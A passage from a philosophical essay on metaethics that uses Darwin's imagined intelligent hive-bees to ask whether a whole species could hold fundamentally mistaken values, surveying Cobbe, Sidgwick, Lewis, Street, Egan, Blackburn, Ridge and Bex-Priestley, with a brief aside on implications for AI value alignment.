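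Conceptual Diversity therefore lets objectivists keep their moral knowledge, but they have to give up the claim that the bees are mistaken. It also has trouble with moral reformers. Suppose that nearly everyone in some society has applied its word for "permissible" to slavery for centuries. If the word applies to whatever the community typically applies it to, the first person to say that slavery is not permissible says something false. Dogramaci could reply that the reformer belongs to a larger community whose use of the word, over a long enough period, excludes slavery. But he admits that it's hard to say where one moral community ends and another begins. An isolated species has clear boundaries, which makes his view more plausible for the hive-bee people than for the Aztecs. But it also means that the first worker to propose sparing the brothers would have been wrong.

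Sinhababu's story of the hospital patient who learns which planet she comes from is a problem here too, because she doesn't seem to find out what is right by finding out what regulates her community's concepts.

Dogramaci anticipates another objection, that he has replaced luck in our beliefs with luck in our concepts. We might have had a moral concept that applied to screaming at purple things, and it seems lucky that we have a better one. He replies that "better" and "right" are our own words, so we already know how to apply them, and there is no further question about which concepts are *really* right. This is a good answer to someone who fears that her moral beliefs are false, but it is less helpful to someone who understands both a human concept and a bee concept and wants to know which to live by.

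The second account, Rationality-Max, comes from David Lewis. On this account, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes her beliefs and actions as rational as possible, given her evidence. Robert Williams has argued that the account implies that communities with different moral codes genuinely disagree. For illustration, he assumes that Kant was right about what makes acts wrong, and that a word means "wrong" if applying it to an act leads directly to blame.

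Williams then imagines two utilitarians who use the word in this way. Sally (not the Sally who argues with Bob about abortion) has considered many cases, discussed them with people she trusts, and concluded that acts are wrong when they fail to maximise happiness. We can interpret her as a reasonable person with a false theory of what is wrong. Suzy has no theory and moves directly from "this act fails to maximise happiness" to applying the word. If we take the word to mean "wrong", it makes sense for her to blame people, but this move is irrational. Williams concludes that there is no definite fact about whether Suzy means "wrong".

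Dogramaci thinks that most people in real moral disputes resemble Suzy. Someone who looks at a pork chop and decides it's fine to eat doesn't consult a background theory first. He also doubts that discussing a question with friends is enough to make a false moral belief rational. If it isn't, there may be no Sallys. But he doesn't defend a theory of moral evidence, and he claims only that Rationality-Max doesn't force us to accept the lottery.

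A hive-bee worker who simply feels that she must kill her brothers is a lot like Suzy. But hive-bees have language and argue about what their community expects, so some of them might work out a theory of duty and defend it carefully. If Williams is right, those bees could genuinely disagree with us. The others would not clearly be talking past us either, because what they mean would be indeterminate, as it is in Suzy's case.

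### How much confidence to lose

How much the hive-bee people should trouble us depends on the chance that they genuinely disagree with us and the chance that they are our peers if they do. Suppose you are 0.99 confident that killing the brothers is wrong. The figures so far put the chance of genuine disagreement with the bees at 0.63, and we can assume for the sake of illustration that it concerns the brothers. Suppose also that there is an even chance that the bees are peers if they disagree. The chance of disagreement with a peer is then 0.63 × 0.5, or 0.315. If you should be only 0.5 confident in that case and 0.99 confident otherwise, your overall confidence should be about

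0.315 × 0.5 + 0.685 × 0.99 ≈ 0.84.

The chance that a Pentar genuinely disagrees with you was about 0.04. Even if a Pentar that disagreed with you was certain to be a peer, your confidence that killing a child is wrong would fall only from 0.99 to about 0.97. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks we should stand firm against peers would lose less confidence in both cases. But the Pentar matters less than the bees because it probably isn't answering our question. The bees are enough like us to be answering it, and perhaps to be good judges of the answer.

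## Whether a whole species could have mistaken values

The hive-bee people should lower our confidence only if they might be right about killing brothers and we might be wrong. This possibility is one form of the mistaken-values scenario, in which an evaluator, or a whole species, has the wrong basic values. Most people can easily understand the scenario, but it is also easy to confuse mistaken values with other kinds of mistake. Some philosophers think the scenario has no content once we exclude those other mistakes.

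### What kind of mistake it would be

For humans and the hive-bee people, the scenario has three forms:

- The bees' values are wrong and ours are right. Their consciences mislead them when they kill their brothers.
- Our values are wrong and theirs are right. The brothers ought to die, and our horror misleads us.
- Both species' values are wrong.

We and the bees could both be wrong about how much weight to give each value. Suppose the bees give the good of the community a weight of 0.9 and the good of the individual 0.1, while we give them 0.3 and 0.7. If the correct weights were 0.6 and 0.4, the bees would care too much about the community and we would care too little. But in a flat contradiction, such as when the bees say that the killing is a duty and we say that it isn't, one side must be right.

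Two species could also share the same mistaken values. Natural selection does little to make social animals care about outsiders they will never need. If outsiders matter a great deal, humans and aliens could agree that they matter little, and both be wrong.

Bees who kill their brothers only because they underestimate the winter stores are making a factual error. A bee might also reason badly. She might know that killing some of the males saves honey and infer that killing all of them in spring would be even better, forgetting that new hives need males. Correcting either mistake would not change her basic values.

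Failing to live up to one's own values is also different from having mistaken values. Darwin describes a swallow that deserts her nestlings when the urge to migrate briefly overpowers the urge to feed them. If she had a mind like ours, he thought, she would suffer agonies of remorse at the end of her journey, because she could not stop picturing them dying of cold and hunger. Her remorse would show that she cares about the nestlings, so nothing is wrong with her values. A swallow with mistaken values would picture the same scene just as vividly and feel that she had done her duty. If no amount of information or reflection would change her mind, her mistake would be a fundamental error. Moral theories differ over whether such errors are possible.

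### Cobbe, Sidgwick and Darwin's answer

The first argument about the morals of Darwin's bees began within two months of the book's publication. Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish philosopher and campaigner for women's rights, attacked the passage in her essay "Darwinism in Morals". (Darwin later dated the essay to 1872, but The Spectator had already noticed it on 15 April 1871.)

Cobbe accepted both evolution and the idea that duties vary with circumstances. Nobody would have a duty to feed the hungry in a world where people needed no food, and immortals could not murder one another. She compared ethics with geometry, which we can use to work out the area of a triangle but not to learn whether a particular field is triangular. In the same way, the principle of benevolence is fixed, but we have to find out what our neighbours need. She objected that the bees' treatment of their brothers could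 not count as benevolence in any circumstances, so Darwin seemed to be imagining a conscience with different principles.

Cobbe thought that this would abolish morality. The human conscience would be like a compass needle that could settle in any direction and be equally trustworthy in all of them, because there was "no pole at all". But this doesn't follow. A needle next to a lump of iron points the wrong way even though the pole still exists. Cobbe could have accepted Darwin's example of intelligent bees and said that their consciences were mistaken. But then she would have had to explain how we know that ours are not, and she wanted people to trust conscience as they trust their other faculties.

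Cobbe also argued that history contains no example of a reversed conscience. She had read about peoples who killed infants or the old, but she believed they did so because they thought it sensible, not because they thought it a duty. The second edition of Darwin's book contains a possible counterexample. A magistrate in Western Australia reported that an Aboriginal man on his farm, whose wife had died of disease, felt a duty to her to kill a woman from a distant tribe. The magistrate threatened him with life in prison. For months the man could hardly eat or rest, then he disappeared for more than a year. He came back in good health, and another of his wives said he had done the killing.

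The story is third-hand, but if it is true, the man's conscience tormented him for *not* killing someone. Even so, this may not be a case of mistaken values. He said his wife's spirit was haunting him because he had not taken a life for hers, and without that belief he might have felt no duty to kill. Darwin also mentions an Indian Thug who sincerely regretted that he had not robbed and strangled as many travellers as his father. Darwin's account of the Thug mentions no belief about spirits, but it is only one sentence long.

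Darwin first answered Cobbe in a letter that Emma Darwin wrote to her on 14 April 1871. He held that among intelligent bees, the principle of acting for the good of the community and the species would still "hold sovereign sway". In the second edition he added that Cobbe had overlooked that bees acquired their instincts for the community's good. On this view the bees share one of our basic values but apply it differently, which Cobbe had already said she could accept.

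But a bee could value the killing for its own sake, regardless of why selection favoured it. If she would still think it a duty after learning that it no longer helped the hive, she doesn't share the principle Darwin attributes to her.

The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick reviewed a collection of Cobbe's essays for the *Academy* in June 1872. He thought Cobbe had misunderstood Darwin, and that Darwin was making only the harmless point that different acts promote the general happiness in different circumstances. Sidgwick also remarked that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution of the population question".

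Sidgwick might have meant only that a cleverer bee would find a gentler way to keep numbers down, perhaps by raising fewer males, without needing to change her basic values. Or he might have meant that she would come to see her brothers' deaths as bad in themselves. The second reading fits his ethics better. According to the abstract of his 1876 article *The theory of evolution in its application to practice*, only utilitarian views give a satisfactory account of notions like "good". A bee who understood what was good would then count her brothers' happiness along with everyone else's, and bees who left it out would be mistaken.

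Darwin doubted that the bee's solution would be milder. He argued that, judging by the habits of "many or most savages", humans had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls, among other methods. This is a fair point about how intelligence affects behaviour. It doesn't show whether the bees would be right, because anyone who thinks the bees would be mistaken can say the same of the humans who killed their daughters.

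Darwin's account of moral language leaves little room for such a mistake. He wrote that the word "ought" seems merely to imply awareness of a rule of conduct, whatever the rule's origin, and noted that we even say a pointer dog ought to point. On this account, a bee who is aware of a rule requiring her to kill her brothers is right to say that she ought to. But a few pages later he called slavery "a great crime" and added that even the most civilised nations had not regarded it as one until quite recently. Those nations were aware of no rule against it. So when he discussed human history, Darwin was willing to say that whole nations had been wrong.

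When Cobbe first read the book, she told Darwin that if people ever generally accepted his theory, it would mean the end of human virtue. In 1883 she stood by that judgment and recalled that Darwin had smiled at her fanaticism in his usual kind way.

### The open question

The main argument that the scenario is coherent applies Moore's point about "good" to the values that evolution gave us. Parents care much more about their own children than about other people's, and we know roughly why selection favoured this. A mother can understand the explanation and still wonder whether it is right to spend so much on her daughter's birthday while other children go hungry. If "right" meant "approved by the feelings that evolution gave us", she would already know the answer from the explanation.

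Her question can easily be understood without supposing that the whole species is mistaken, though. Evolution gave her a sense of fairness as well as love for her daughter. She might be asking whether her favouritism fits with everything else she values, or whether she would still approve of it after more thought. Yudkowsky's theory allows for both, because he thinks people can't tell what their morality implies just by looking inward. So the question would seem open even if "right" referred to something that evolution put in her.

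To rule this out, we have to ask about all our values at once. Suppose that every human would approve of some practice after learning all the facts and reflecting faultlessly. If it is still an open question whether the practice is right, no fact about human approval can settle it. The question seems open to many people, but they may be less reliable judges of it than of the mother's question. Nobody has met a person who has finished reflecting, so when we try to imagine one, we may be picturing someone who has only thought for a long time and could still have missed something.

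Even if it is an open question whether what idealised humans approve of is right, that shows less than Moore hoped. "Right" and "approved by idealised humans" could differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do.

Another argument starts from the fact that a person can have mistaken values. It seems that a village or a nation can too, as Darwin thought nations that allowed slavery did. No number of people sharing a value makes it right, so a whole species should also be capable of having mistaken values.

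The fact that any one human could have mistaken values does not by itself show that all humans could. Any coin might be counterfeit, but as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle observed, there can be counterfeit coins only where there are genuine ones. If human values set the standard for what is right, any one person's values could depart from it, but everyone's could not. The argument from individuals therefore works only if something other than human values sets the standard, and that is what the two sides disagree about.

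### Consistent Caligulas and future Tuesdays

Street thinks that someone who has the facts right and whose values fit together cannot have mistaken values. Her paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", people with bizarre values who know every relevant fact and are perfectly consistent. One of them, borrowed from Gibbard, is a Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer. Street holds that this Caligula has reason to torture people.

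Her title refers to a man invented by Derek Parfit in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The man cares about his pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be just as bad on a Tuesday and that he will be the one suffering it, and he doesn't think Tuesdays are special. Parfit considers this pattern of concern irrational, because the fact that agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less.

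Street answers partly by asking what this man would be like. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes one of her two readings, on which his preferences change at midnight. He books the operation cheerfully on Monday and bitterly regrets it on Tuesday. Street points out that his earlier self is then effectively plotting to make his Tuesday self suffer. Perhaps we think something has gone wrong because one self is mistreating another, and not because the man is mistaken about what matters.

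Alternatively, the man could stay indifferent throughout Tuesday. But if he doesn't mind what he feels on the operating table, it is hard to see why we should call it agony. His choice would be no stranger than preferring to have a tooth out on a day when the dentist has anaesthetic.

Parfit's verdict is most convincing for a man between these two. He is in dreadful pain and screams for it to stop, while sincerely judging that it doesn't matter because it is Tuesday. Most people would say that this man is wrong about something. Street could reply that he isn't ideally coherent, since he desperately wants the pain to end but judges that it doesn't matter. Parfit's example is less decisive than it first appears, because it is hard to describe someone who really suffers, really doesn't care and has no conflict among his attitudes.

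Caligula is a better test, because the suffering he causes is someone else's and need not conflict with anything he wants. Street replies that we tend to picture the Roman emperor, who presumably had friends, fears and some affection for his family, and so had values that could give him a reason to stop. A being with no aim except other people's suffering would be much less like a human than the emperor was. She also asks us to set aside our intuitions about what counts as a *moral* reason and consider only what Caligula has reason to do overall.

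Someone could accept everything Street says about Caligula's reasons and still hold that his torturing people is morally wrong. On that view, Caligula would be making a moral mistake if he denied that it was wrong, but he would not be making a mistake by continuing. Many people who say that the hive-bee people have mistaken values also mean that the bees have a reason to stop, whether or not anything the bees care about would lead them to see it.

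An evolutionary history can make such eccentrics easier to imagine. Suppose a species has to shed its shell every seventh day, which is agonising, and individuals who dread it put it off and die. Selection might then produce a species that feels the pain but never minds the prospect of it. Their indifference would no longer be baffling, but Parfit could still ask whether they were right to be indifferent to all agony on the seventh day, including agony that had nothing to do with their shells, and their evolutionary history wouldn't settle the question.

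### How much could be wrong

Joe Carlsmith's essay "Alienation and meta-ethics (or: is it possible you should maximize helium?)" (2021) considers an extreme version of the scenario. Humans don't care about helium for its own sake. But if moral truth has nothing to do with what anyone cares about, it is hard to rule out that we ought to produce as much helium as we can. If we ought to, our values would differ from the moral truth roughly as the Pentars' values differ from ours.

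An objectivist can say that helium obviously doesn't matter, and that we can be as sure of this as of anything in ethics. But that confidence comes from the same values that the scenario puts in question. Others will say that if an oracle told them to maximise helium, they would shrug and go on looking after their children. They may suspect that the oracle means something different by "should" than they do.

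Davidson's principle of charity supports that suspicion. If the truth about what we should do were about helium, nearly everything humans have ever said with the word "should" would be false, and an interpreter would have good reason to think we were talking about something else. But if we are wrong only about how much strangers matter, most of what we say about cruelty, promises and care for children can still be true. So a species could more easily have a few mistaken values, even very important ones, than be wrong about everything. The hive-bee people's belief that they have a duty to kill their brothers is a mistake of this limited kind, since we would accept many of their other judgments.

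Dale and Saad (2024) argue in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that the depth of the mistake also matters for artificial intelligence. Many proposals for making AI systems safe would have them act on human preferences. If evolution has distorted those preferences, or if engineers misjudge which of them to trust, a system could inherit the errors. Dale and Saad think the results might be tolerable if our moral beliefs are only slightly off. If our beliefs are badly wrong, they think we should expect a moral catastrophe, though not obviously a worse one than we would cause by acting on the same values ourselves. The most ambitious argument they consider concludes that human values are "deeply, universally, and irremediably mistaken". In that case it wouldn't help to tell a system to follow whichever moral theory is true, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgment.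 They don't claim that this argument is sound, but they point out that even unsound arguments can affect how confident engineers should be in the values they choose.

### Conceivable, possible and probable

A scenario is conceivable if we can suppose it without contradicting ourselves. It is possible if things really could have been that way, and probable if we should expect it. People who discuss mistaken values often slide from one of these to another.

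If moral truths are necessary, we can conceive of moral errors that are not possible. We can conceive of the bees being wrong about killing their brothers and of our being wrong about it, but only one of these is possible. A species' values are contingent, however, so an objectivist can easily allow that *some* species could have mistaken values. For example, our own descendants might lose their objection to torture.

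The reply to the argument from evolution doesn't require both outcomes to be possible, just as people can disagree about Goldbach's conjecture even though only one answer is possible. If the question "Who is right about the brothers?" makes sense whichever answer is correct, that is a good sign that humans and bees are addressing the same question.

We can suppose without contradiction that the bees have given the wrong answer to our question. This refutes the claim that the meaning of "wrong" makes genuine disagreement with a different species impossible, but not the argument from evolution, which says only that such disagreement is improbable. The scenario is relevant to that probability only as evidence about what moral words mean.

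Some invented numbers show how much difference that evidence could make. The earlier estimate was a 0.04 chance that a human and a Pentar share a question if their values conflict. Suppose this came from giving a 0.1 chance to a theory on which "wrong" can keep its meaning however much a species' values differ from ours. If the theory is true, the Pentar's word has a 0.4 chance of qualifying, and if it is false, the word has none. If we were twice as likely to find the question about idealised human approval open when the theory is true as when it is false, finding it open would raise the theory's probability to 0.18 and the chance of a shared question to about 0.07. If we were ten times as likely, they would rise to 0.53 and about 0.21.

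Genuine disagreement with the Pentar is still improbable in both cases, though in the second it is about five times more likely than before. The size of the change depends on whether Yudkowsky can explain why the question seems open.

A low chance of disagreement doesn't make it likely that our values are right. Suppose someone has ten basic values, is 95% sure of each, and treats the doubts as independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, so she should think there is about a 40% chance that at least one is mistaken. Learning that other humans share all ten should reassure her less than she might expect. If they all inherited these values from the same ancestors, they could all have inherited the same mistake, just as thermometers from one factory could all read two degrees too high because the factory miscalibrated them.

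## Which theories of morality allow for mistaken values

More information or better reasoning might expose a mistake that a whole species inherits, so such a mistake isn't necessarily a fundamental error. To test which moral theories allow for fundamental error, suppose that a hive-bee worker has learned every relevant fact, reasoned faultlessly, and still thinks she ought to kill her brothers. A human, Nora, has done the same and still thinks the killing is wrong. Could either of them be mistaken?

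The answer depends partly on what faultless reflection involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether emotions distort moral judgment or sometimes help it. If Nora and the worker had to set their emotions aside, they might end up agreeing or having no moral views at all. Suppose instead that both keep the feelings they started with.

### Objective truths and natural properties

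Robust objectivists think that moral truths don't depend on anyone's responses. On this view, both Nora and the worker could be fundamentally mistaken, and no amount of reflection guarantees that either will reach the truth.

Objectivists can still hope that such errors are rare. Many blame lasting moral disputes on self-interest, bias or too little systematic thought, and Parfit suggested that people haven't practised secular ethics long enough to rule out future agreement. But these explanations don't apply to the worker, who has already overcome all these obstacles. If the worker can still be wrong, Nora needs some reason to think that she isn't in the same position. Nora can't say that the moral truth caused her belief if moral truths don't cause beliefs.

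Naturalists like Boyd can also allow for fundamental error, but of an odd kind. Boyd held that when people use "good" in moral contexts, they are all talking about "a single objective property". Since Nora knows every fact, she knows which property regulates her use of "wrong", and on Boyd's theory the word refers to that property. She could stay mistaken only by refusing to draw that conclusion, as Sinhababu's hospital patient does. Whether her error is then fundamental depends on whether a faultless reasoner would have to accept the correct theory of reference.

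If a different property regulates the worker's word, she and Nora are talking about different things. The worker could still be mistaken about the property her own word refers to, but that would not be the mistake Nora wanted to accuse her of.

### Lewis on what we would value

Theories that define value by how people would respond under ideal conditions leave less room for mistaken values. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999) defines values as the things of a suitable kind that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis has to explain what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

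In his view, to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes wants to smoke but doesn't value smoking. The conditions are ideal when someone imagines the thing as fully and vividly as possible. To find out whether the brothers' survival is a value, the worker would have to imagine their lives and deaths in detail, and then see whether she wanted to want them to live.

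People often haven't done this, so they can be wrong about value. Lewis calls his theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, but he says it doesn't make our beliefs about value automatically true. Once the worker has imagined everything, though, she can no longer be wrong about value if "we" are the hive-bee people. The same is true of humans who have imagined everything, if "we" are humans.

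Lewis lets the scope of "we" vary. On his account, someone who calls a thing a value makes several claims at once and stands by the strongest one that turns out to be true. The boldest is that all humans are disposed to value it. If that is false, she can fall back on the claim that nearly everyone alive today is so disposed, then that she and the person she is talking to are, and finally that she alone is.

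Nora could widen "we" further to include the hive-bee people. The brothers' survival would then not be a value, because the bees wouldn't value it, and their deaths wouldn't be one either, because humans wouldn't value those. If she and the worker each speak only for their own species, both can be right, but then they aren't disagreeing. With the wider "we", they are answering the same question, and Nora can get it wrong. But her mistake would not be fundamental, because it would be about what bees are disposed to value, and she would correct it by learning more about bees.

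Lewis also denies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying it. We could try to avoid the problem by defining "value" in terms of our actual dispositions. Then we could say that killing brothers would still have been bad if our ancestors had lived in hives. But people with that history could define their word in terms of their own dispositions and say the opposite. Lewis thought defining "value" this way made the worry harder to express but didn't remove it.

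Other theories of this type differ over whose standards count. On the simplest, which *What Would Lewis Do?* gives as an example, the good is what one would desire in ideal circumstances, so each person sets her own standard. Yudkowsky's theory similarly ties "right" to the speaker's own idealised morality. Chappell appeals instead to standards common to all fully reasonable agents. If those standards settle the matter of the brothers, Nora and the worker can't both have reflected faultlessly, whatever they think.

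Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory, which Smith (1989) mentions as a related view, uses the same judge for everyone. The observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. The worker could be fundamentally mistaken by this standard if no amount of reflection would make her impartial. However, Firth's observer has to be a normal member of some species. An otherwise normal human observer might condemn the killing, while an otherwise normal hive-bee person might approve of it.

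Even with a settled theory of value, we wouldn't directly know which acts are wrong. Smith argues that a theory of rightness would derive partly from a theory of value, so Nora couldn't infer a duty not to kill the brothers from the value of their lives alone.

### Relativism and error theory

If moral truth depends on a group's standards, an individual can be mistaken about what those standards require. A worker bee might think her hive's standards allow her to spare a sickly brother when they don't. But the hive's most basic standards can't be mistaken, because there is nothing else for them to match. Under the crudest form of subjectivism, "killing brothers is wrong" only reports that the speaker disapproves of it, so she can be mistaken only about her own attitudes.

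These views have trouble explaining why Nora and the worker seem to disagree. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, discusses this problem for theories on which a sentence's content varies with the speaker's context. He argues that two alternatives that seem to solve it do not.

According to assessor relativism, the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. This view at least gives Nora and the worker a single claim to disagree about, since Nora accepts that the killing is wrong and the worker rejects that claim. For any one assessor, at most one of them is right. Each is wrong by the other's standards, and the worker remains wrong by Nora's however long the worker reflects. But neither can find herself in fundamental error when she judges by her own idealised standards.

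Mackie's error theory implies that the worker's claim that the killing is a duty and Nora's claim that it is wrong are both false. Each is therefore right to deny the other's claim. Their beliefs conflict, but neither has missed the correct values, since there are none. If a faultless reasoner would eventually discover this and stop making such claims, the error isn't fundamental either. Mackie thought that variation in moral codes was easier to explain by different ways of life than by distorted perceptions of objective values, and the hive would be an extreme example.

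Lewis conceded to Mackie that, strictly speaking, a genuine value would have to meet a condition that nothing could meet. He thought that what his own theory describes deserves the name "value" only imperfectly.

### Egan's argument against Blackburn

Expressivists, who are modern non-cognitivists, think a moral sentence expresses an attitude such as disapproval. Simon Blackburn, whose version is called quasi-realism, tries to show that expressivists can still say most of what objectivists say. On his view, "It is true that torture is wrong" expresses the same disapproval as "torture is wrong". "Torture would be wrong whatever we thought of it" expresses disapproval of torture in all circumstances, including those in which we like it. So Nora can say that killing brothers would be wrong even if humans had evolved in hives.

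It is less clear how she could think that her own disapproval of the killing might be mistaken. If she wants rain and it stays dry, she is disappointed, but her desire was not a mistake. Blackburn answers that she admires qualities such as information, imagination, sensitivity and coherence, and knows that a lack of them can lead to bad opinions. When she doubts her disapproval, she fears that she would change her mind if she had more of these qualities.

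Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, explains this by imagining a hall of possible observers. Nora might most want to be like Irene, who is better informed and more sensitive. Irene might want to be like Jon, and so on, until the path reaches Edna, who sees no way to improve. (The path could also go on forever, in which case the truth is whatever no later observer would overturn. Or it could lead back to Irene, in which case the truth is whatever everyone in the circle agrees on.) Nothing guarantees that everyone's path leads to Edna. The worker's path might end with someone who also sees no way to improve, but who thinks the brothers should die.

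Diverging paths are what cause the trouble for Blackburn in Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, which appeared in 2007. Egan calls a belief stable if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead her to abandon it. Applied to Nora and the worker, his argument goes like this:

1. The worker's belief that she has a duty to kill could be stable and still be mistaken.
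2. On Blackburn's account, Nora's belief is mistaken only if some improvement would lead her to abandon it.
3. If Nora's belief is stable, no improvement would lead her to abandon it.
4. So Nora knows, without looking into the matter, that none of her stable moral beliefs is mistaken.
5. But nobody has a guarantee like this against a kind of error that other people can make.

Nora can accept step 1 because she doesn't have to share the worker's view of what counts as an improvement. But under step 4 she has a protection that the worker lacks, and under step 5 no one has such a protection. Blackburn himself had called it "unpardonably smug" to exempt oneself from the defects one sees in others.

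An expressivist bee could follow the same argument and conclude that *she* was the one with the guarantee. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, suggests that this makes the guarantee implausible and possibly incoherent.

Ridge also points out that "a series of improvements" could mean several things. Suppose a drug would make the worker admire nothing except loyalty to the hive. She would refuse it now, but if she took it, she would be glad she did. Ridge thinks the argument works best if every change must look like an improvement to the believer when she makes it. If a belief would survive every such series of changes, she has no rational way to give it up.

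### Attempts to repair the view

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused changes that *are* improvements with changes that the believer would *regard* as improvements. He accepted that a belief is true if no real improvement would undermine it, but denied that it is true if nothing the believer could recognise as an improvement would undermine it. So Nora could hold a stable belief and still be wrong, because she might not recognise the change that would correct her as an improvement.

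This reply makes sense for an objectivist, but an expressivist has to explain what Nora is thinking when she supposes it. In a 2015 article, Sebastian Köhler argued that Blackburn hadn't explained this. For an expressivist, calling a change an improvement means approving of it. So Nora would have to think that no change she approves of would alter her view, while approving of a change that she thinks might alter it.

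Ridge answers that these thoughts are compatible, because what *would* happen is different from what *could* happen. He believes his pen would fall if he dropped it, but he hasn't completely ruled out that a fairy would keep it in the air. Nora can likewise believe her view would survive every improvement, while allowing for a remote possibility that she will meet evidence that makes it reasonable to give it up. When she says she might be wrong, she has that possibility in mind.

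The problem returns if Nora is certain that no possible improvement could change her view, because then she can't coherently think that it might be mistaken. But Ridge says that anyone so certain is already smug, whether or not she is an expressivist. He is confident that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, but he gives some probability to the view that nothing is good at all, because several very capable philosophers have argued for it.

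This is a good defence of Nora's ordinary doubts, but it doesn't cover a belief that is beyond correction when she doesn't know that it is. Bex-Priestley argues that expressivists have to accept this claim: necessarily, if a judgment of mine is stable, it is true. A judgment is "stable" here if no possible change the person would endorse could lead her to give it up. Nora may not know which of her judgments are stable, but she can't coherently suppose that one of them is both stable and false, as an objectivist easily can.

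Ridge had considered a similar objection. He replied that if he imagines becoming completely dogmatic about some moral question, he can still use his present standards to criticise the person he would become. That reply covers only beliefs that would become stable through a change he now rejects, and not Bex-Priestley's case of a belief that his present standards already cannot correct.

Bex-Priestley concludes that quasi-realism fails as Blackburn first described it, but that expressivists can live with this. They have three options:

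- They can hope that everyone's path of improvement leads to the same place, so that even the worker would eventually change her mind.
- They can say that the worker's settled judgments are true as well, and that we don't really disagree with her.
- They can deny step 5 and accept that each person has a guarantee about herself that she doesn't have about others.

He prefers to deny step 5, because he can't believe that a consistent Caligula who says it is right to torture people is speaking the truth. He doesn't think this makes him arrogant. He still thinks any of his moral views might be wrong, and that many people are better at ethics than he is. He has also never met anyone he believes is hopelessly cut off from the moral truth. He knows this from experience rather than in advance, but he doesn't see why that should matter to ordinary moral life.

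That seems right as long as everyone he meets is human. But what we know about the hive-bee worker suggests that she is cut off from the truth as Nora sees it. A difference that hardly matters between two humans becomes very noticeable between two species. Each species could use the same reasoning to declare itself correctable and the other beyond correction.

The guarantee also applies only to Nora. She can coherently suppose that all other humans have stable, mistaken values, and even that her own present values are wrong, as long as she could correct them. But she can't coherently suppose that all humans, including her, have mistaken values that they could not correct.

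### Room for error and the cost of knowledge

The theories give very different verdicts on Nora and the worker. Some of the entries involve a choice between versions of a theory.

| Theory | Could the worker be in fundamental error? | Could Nora? | Is their dispute genuine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust objectivism | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they are asking about the same truths |
| Naturalism, one property for both | Yes, if she can miss what her word refers to | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
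| Naturalism, a property for each species | Only about her own property | Only about her own property | No |
| Ideal responses of one's own species | No | No | No |
| Ideal responses of all reasonable agents | No | No | Yes, but one of them has reflected badly |
| Group relativism | No | No | Only as a clash of attitudes |
| Assessor relativism | Yes, by Nora's standards | Yes, by the worker's standards | Yes |
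| Error theory | Her claim is false, but reflection might reveal this | Her claim is false, but reflection might reveal this | Yes, though neither has missed the correct values |
| Expressivism | Yes, as Nora sees it | Not as she sees it herself | Yes, as a clash of attitudes |

Objectivism can give Nora and the worker one question whose answer doesn't depend on either of them, but then it is hard to explain how either could know the answer. If value is what our own species would favour after reflection, we have a fairly clear way to find out what is valuable. We learn the facts, imagine them vividly and see what we want. But on this view we can't be permanently wrong, and the worker can use the same method to reach the opposite verdict without contradicting us.

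Expressivism seems to avoid the trade-off. By the attitude test, Nora and the worker genuinely disagree, and Bex-Priestley thinks expressivists can also deal with a sceptic more easily than realists can. A realist needs evidence that the fault lies in Caligula's moral faculties rather than in her own. An expressivist can reply that she can't coherently think of herself as a hopeless inquirer, so she doesn't have to answer the radical sceptic.

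But Nora's inability to coherently doubt something is not evidence that it is true. The worker can't coherently think of herself as hopeless either. Bex-Priestley would answer that Nora is a decent moral inquirer because of her qualities, such as sympathy, and not because she is Nora. The worker would likewise cite the qualities she admires in herself. This exchange gives some support to Street's 2011 argument that her evolutionary challenge applies to quasi-realists as much as to realists. Expressivism makes one kind of doubt impossible to state, but it gives Nora no independent reason to trust her standards over the worker's.

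An objectivist could avoid the trade-off by holding that careful reflection reliably leads to the truth. That would give her both a shared question and a way to answer it. But then at least one of Nora and the worker hasn't reflected carefully, and the objectivist would need to say which one and how she knows.

### Is the intuition evidence?

Many people find it coherent to suppose that the hive-bee people, or humans, have fundamentally mistaken values. Several theories in the table rule this out for one or both groups. Whether that counts against those theories depends on how much we should trust the intuition.

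On one view, a theory of moral judgment has to fit how competent people think and talk, which normally includes some doubt about their own views. A passenger checking the road can tell the driver that she doesn't think any cars are coming but might be wrong, and people say similar things about moral questions. Egan thinks the ban on smugness is also an important part of ordinary moral thinking. If a theory can't make sense of a thought that people plainly have, that is a reason to reject it unless its defenders can explain the thought away.

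The opposite answer is that ordinary people have no opinion about fundamental error, because it is a philosopher's notion. As Bex-Priestley says, ordinary people don't think about what they can know before any experience. When they say that a moral view might be wrong, they probably mean that someone could still show them why. A correct analysis of value might also surprise us, so seeming to imagine an exception wouldn't prove that one is possible.

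Ridge offers an example closer to the disputed case. He finds nothing odd in saying that one has excellent evidence for a moral view, doubts that further investigation will overturn it, and still might be mistaken. But someone who says this leaves open a small chance that investigation will overturn the view. The example therefore fits his own account and is not evidence that people can make sense of an error they could never discover.

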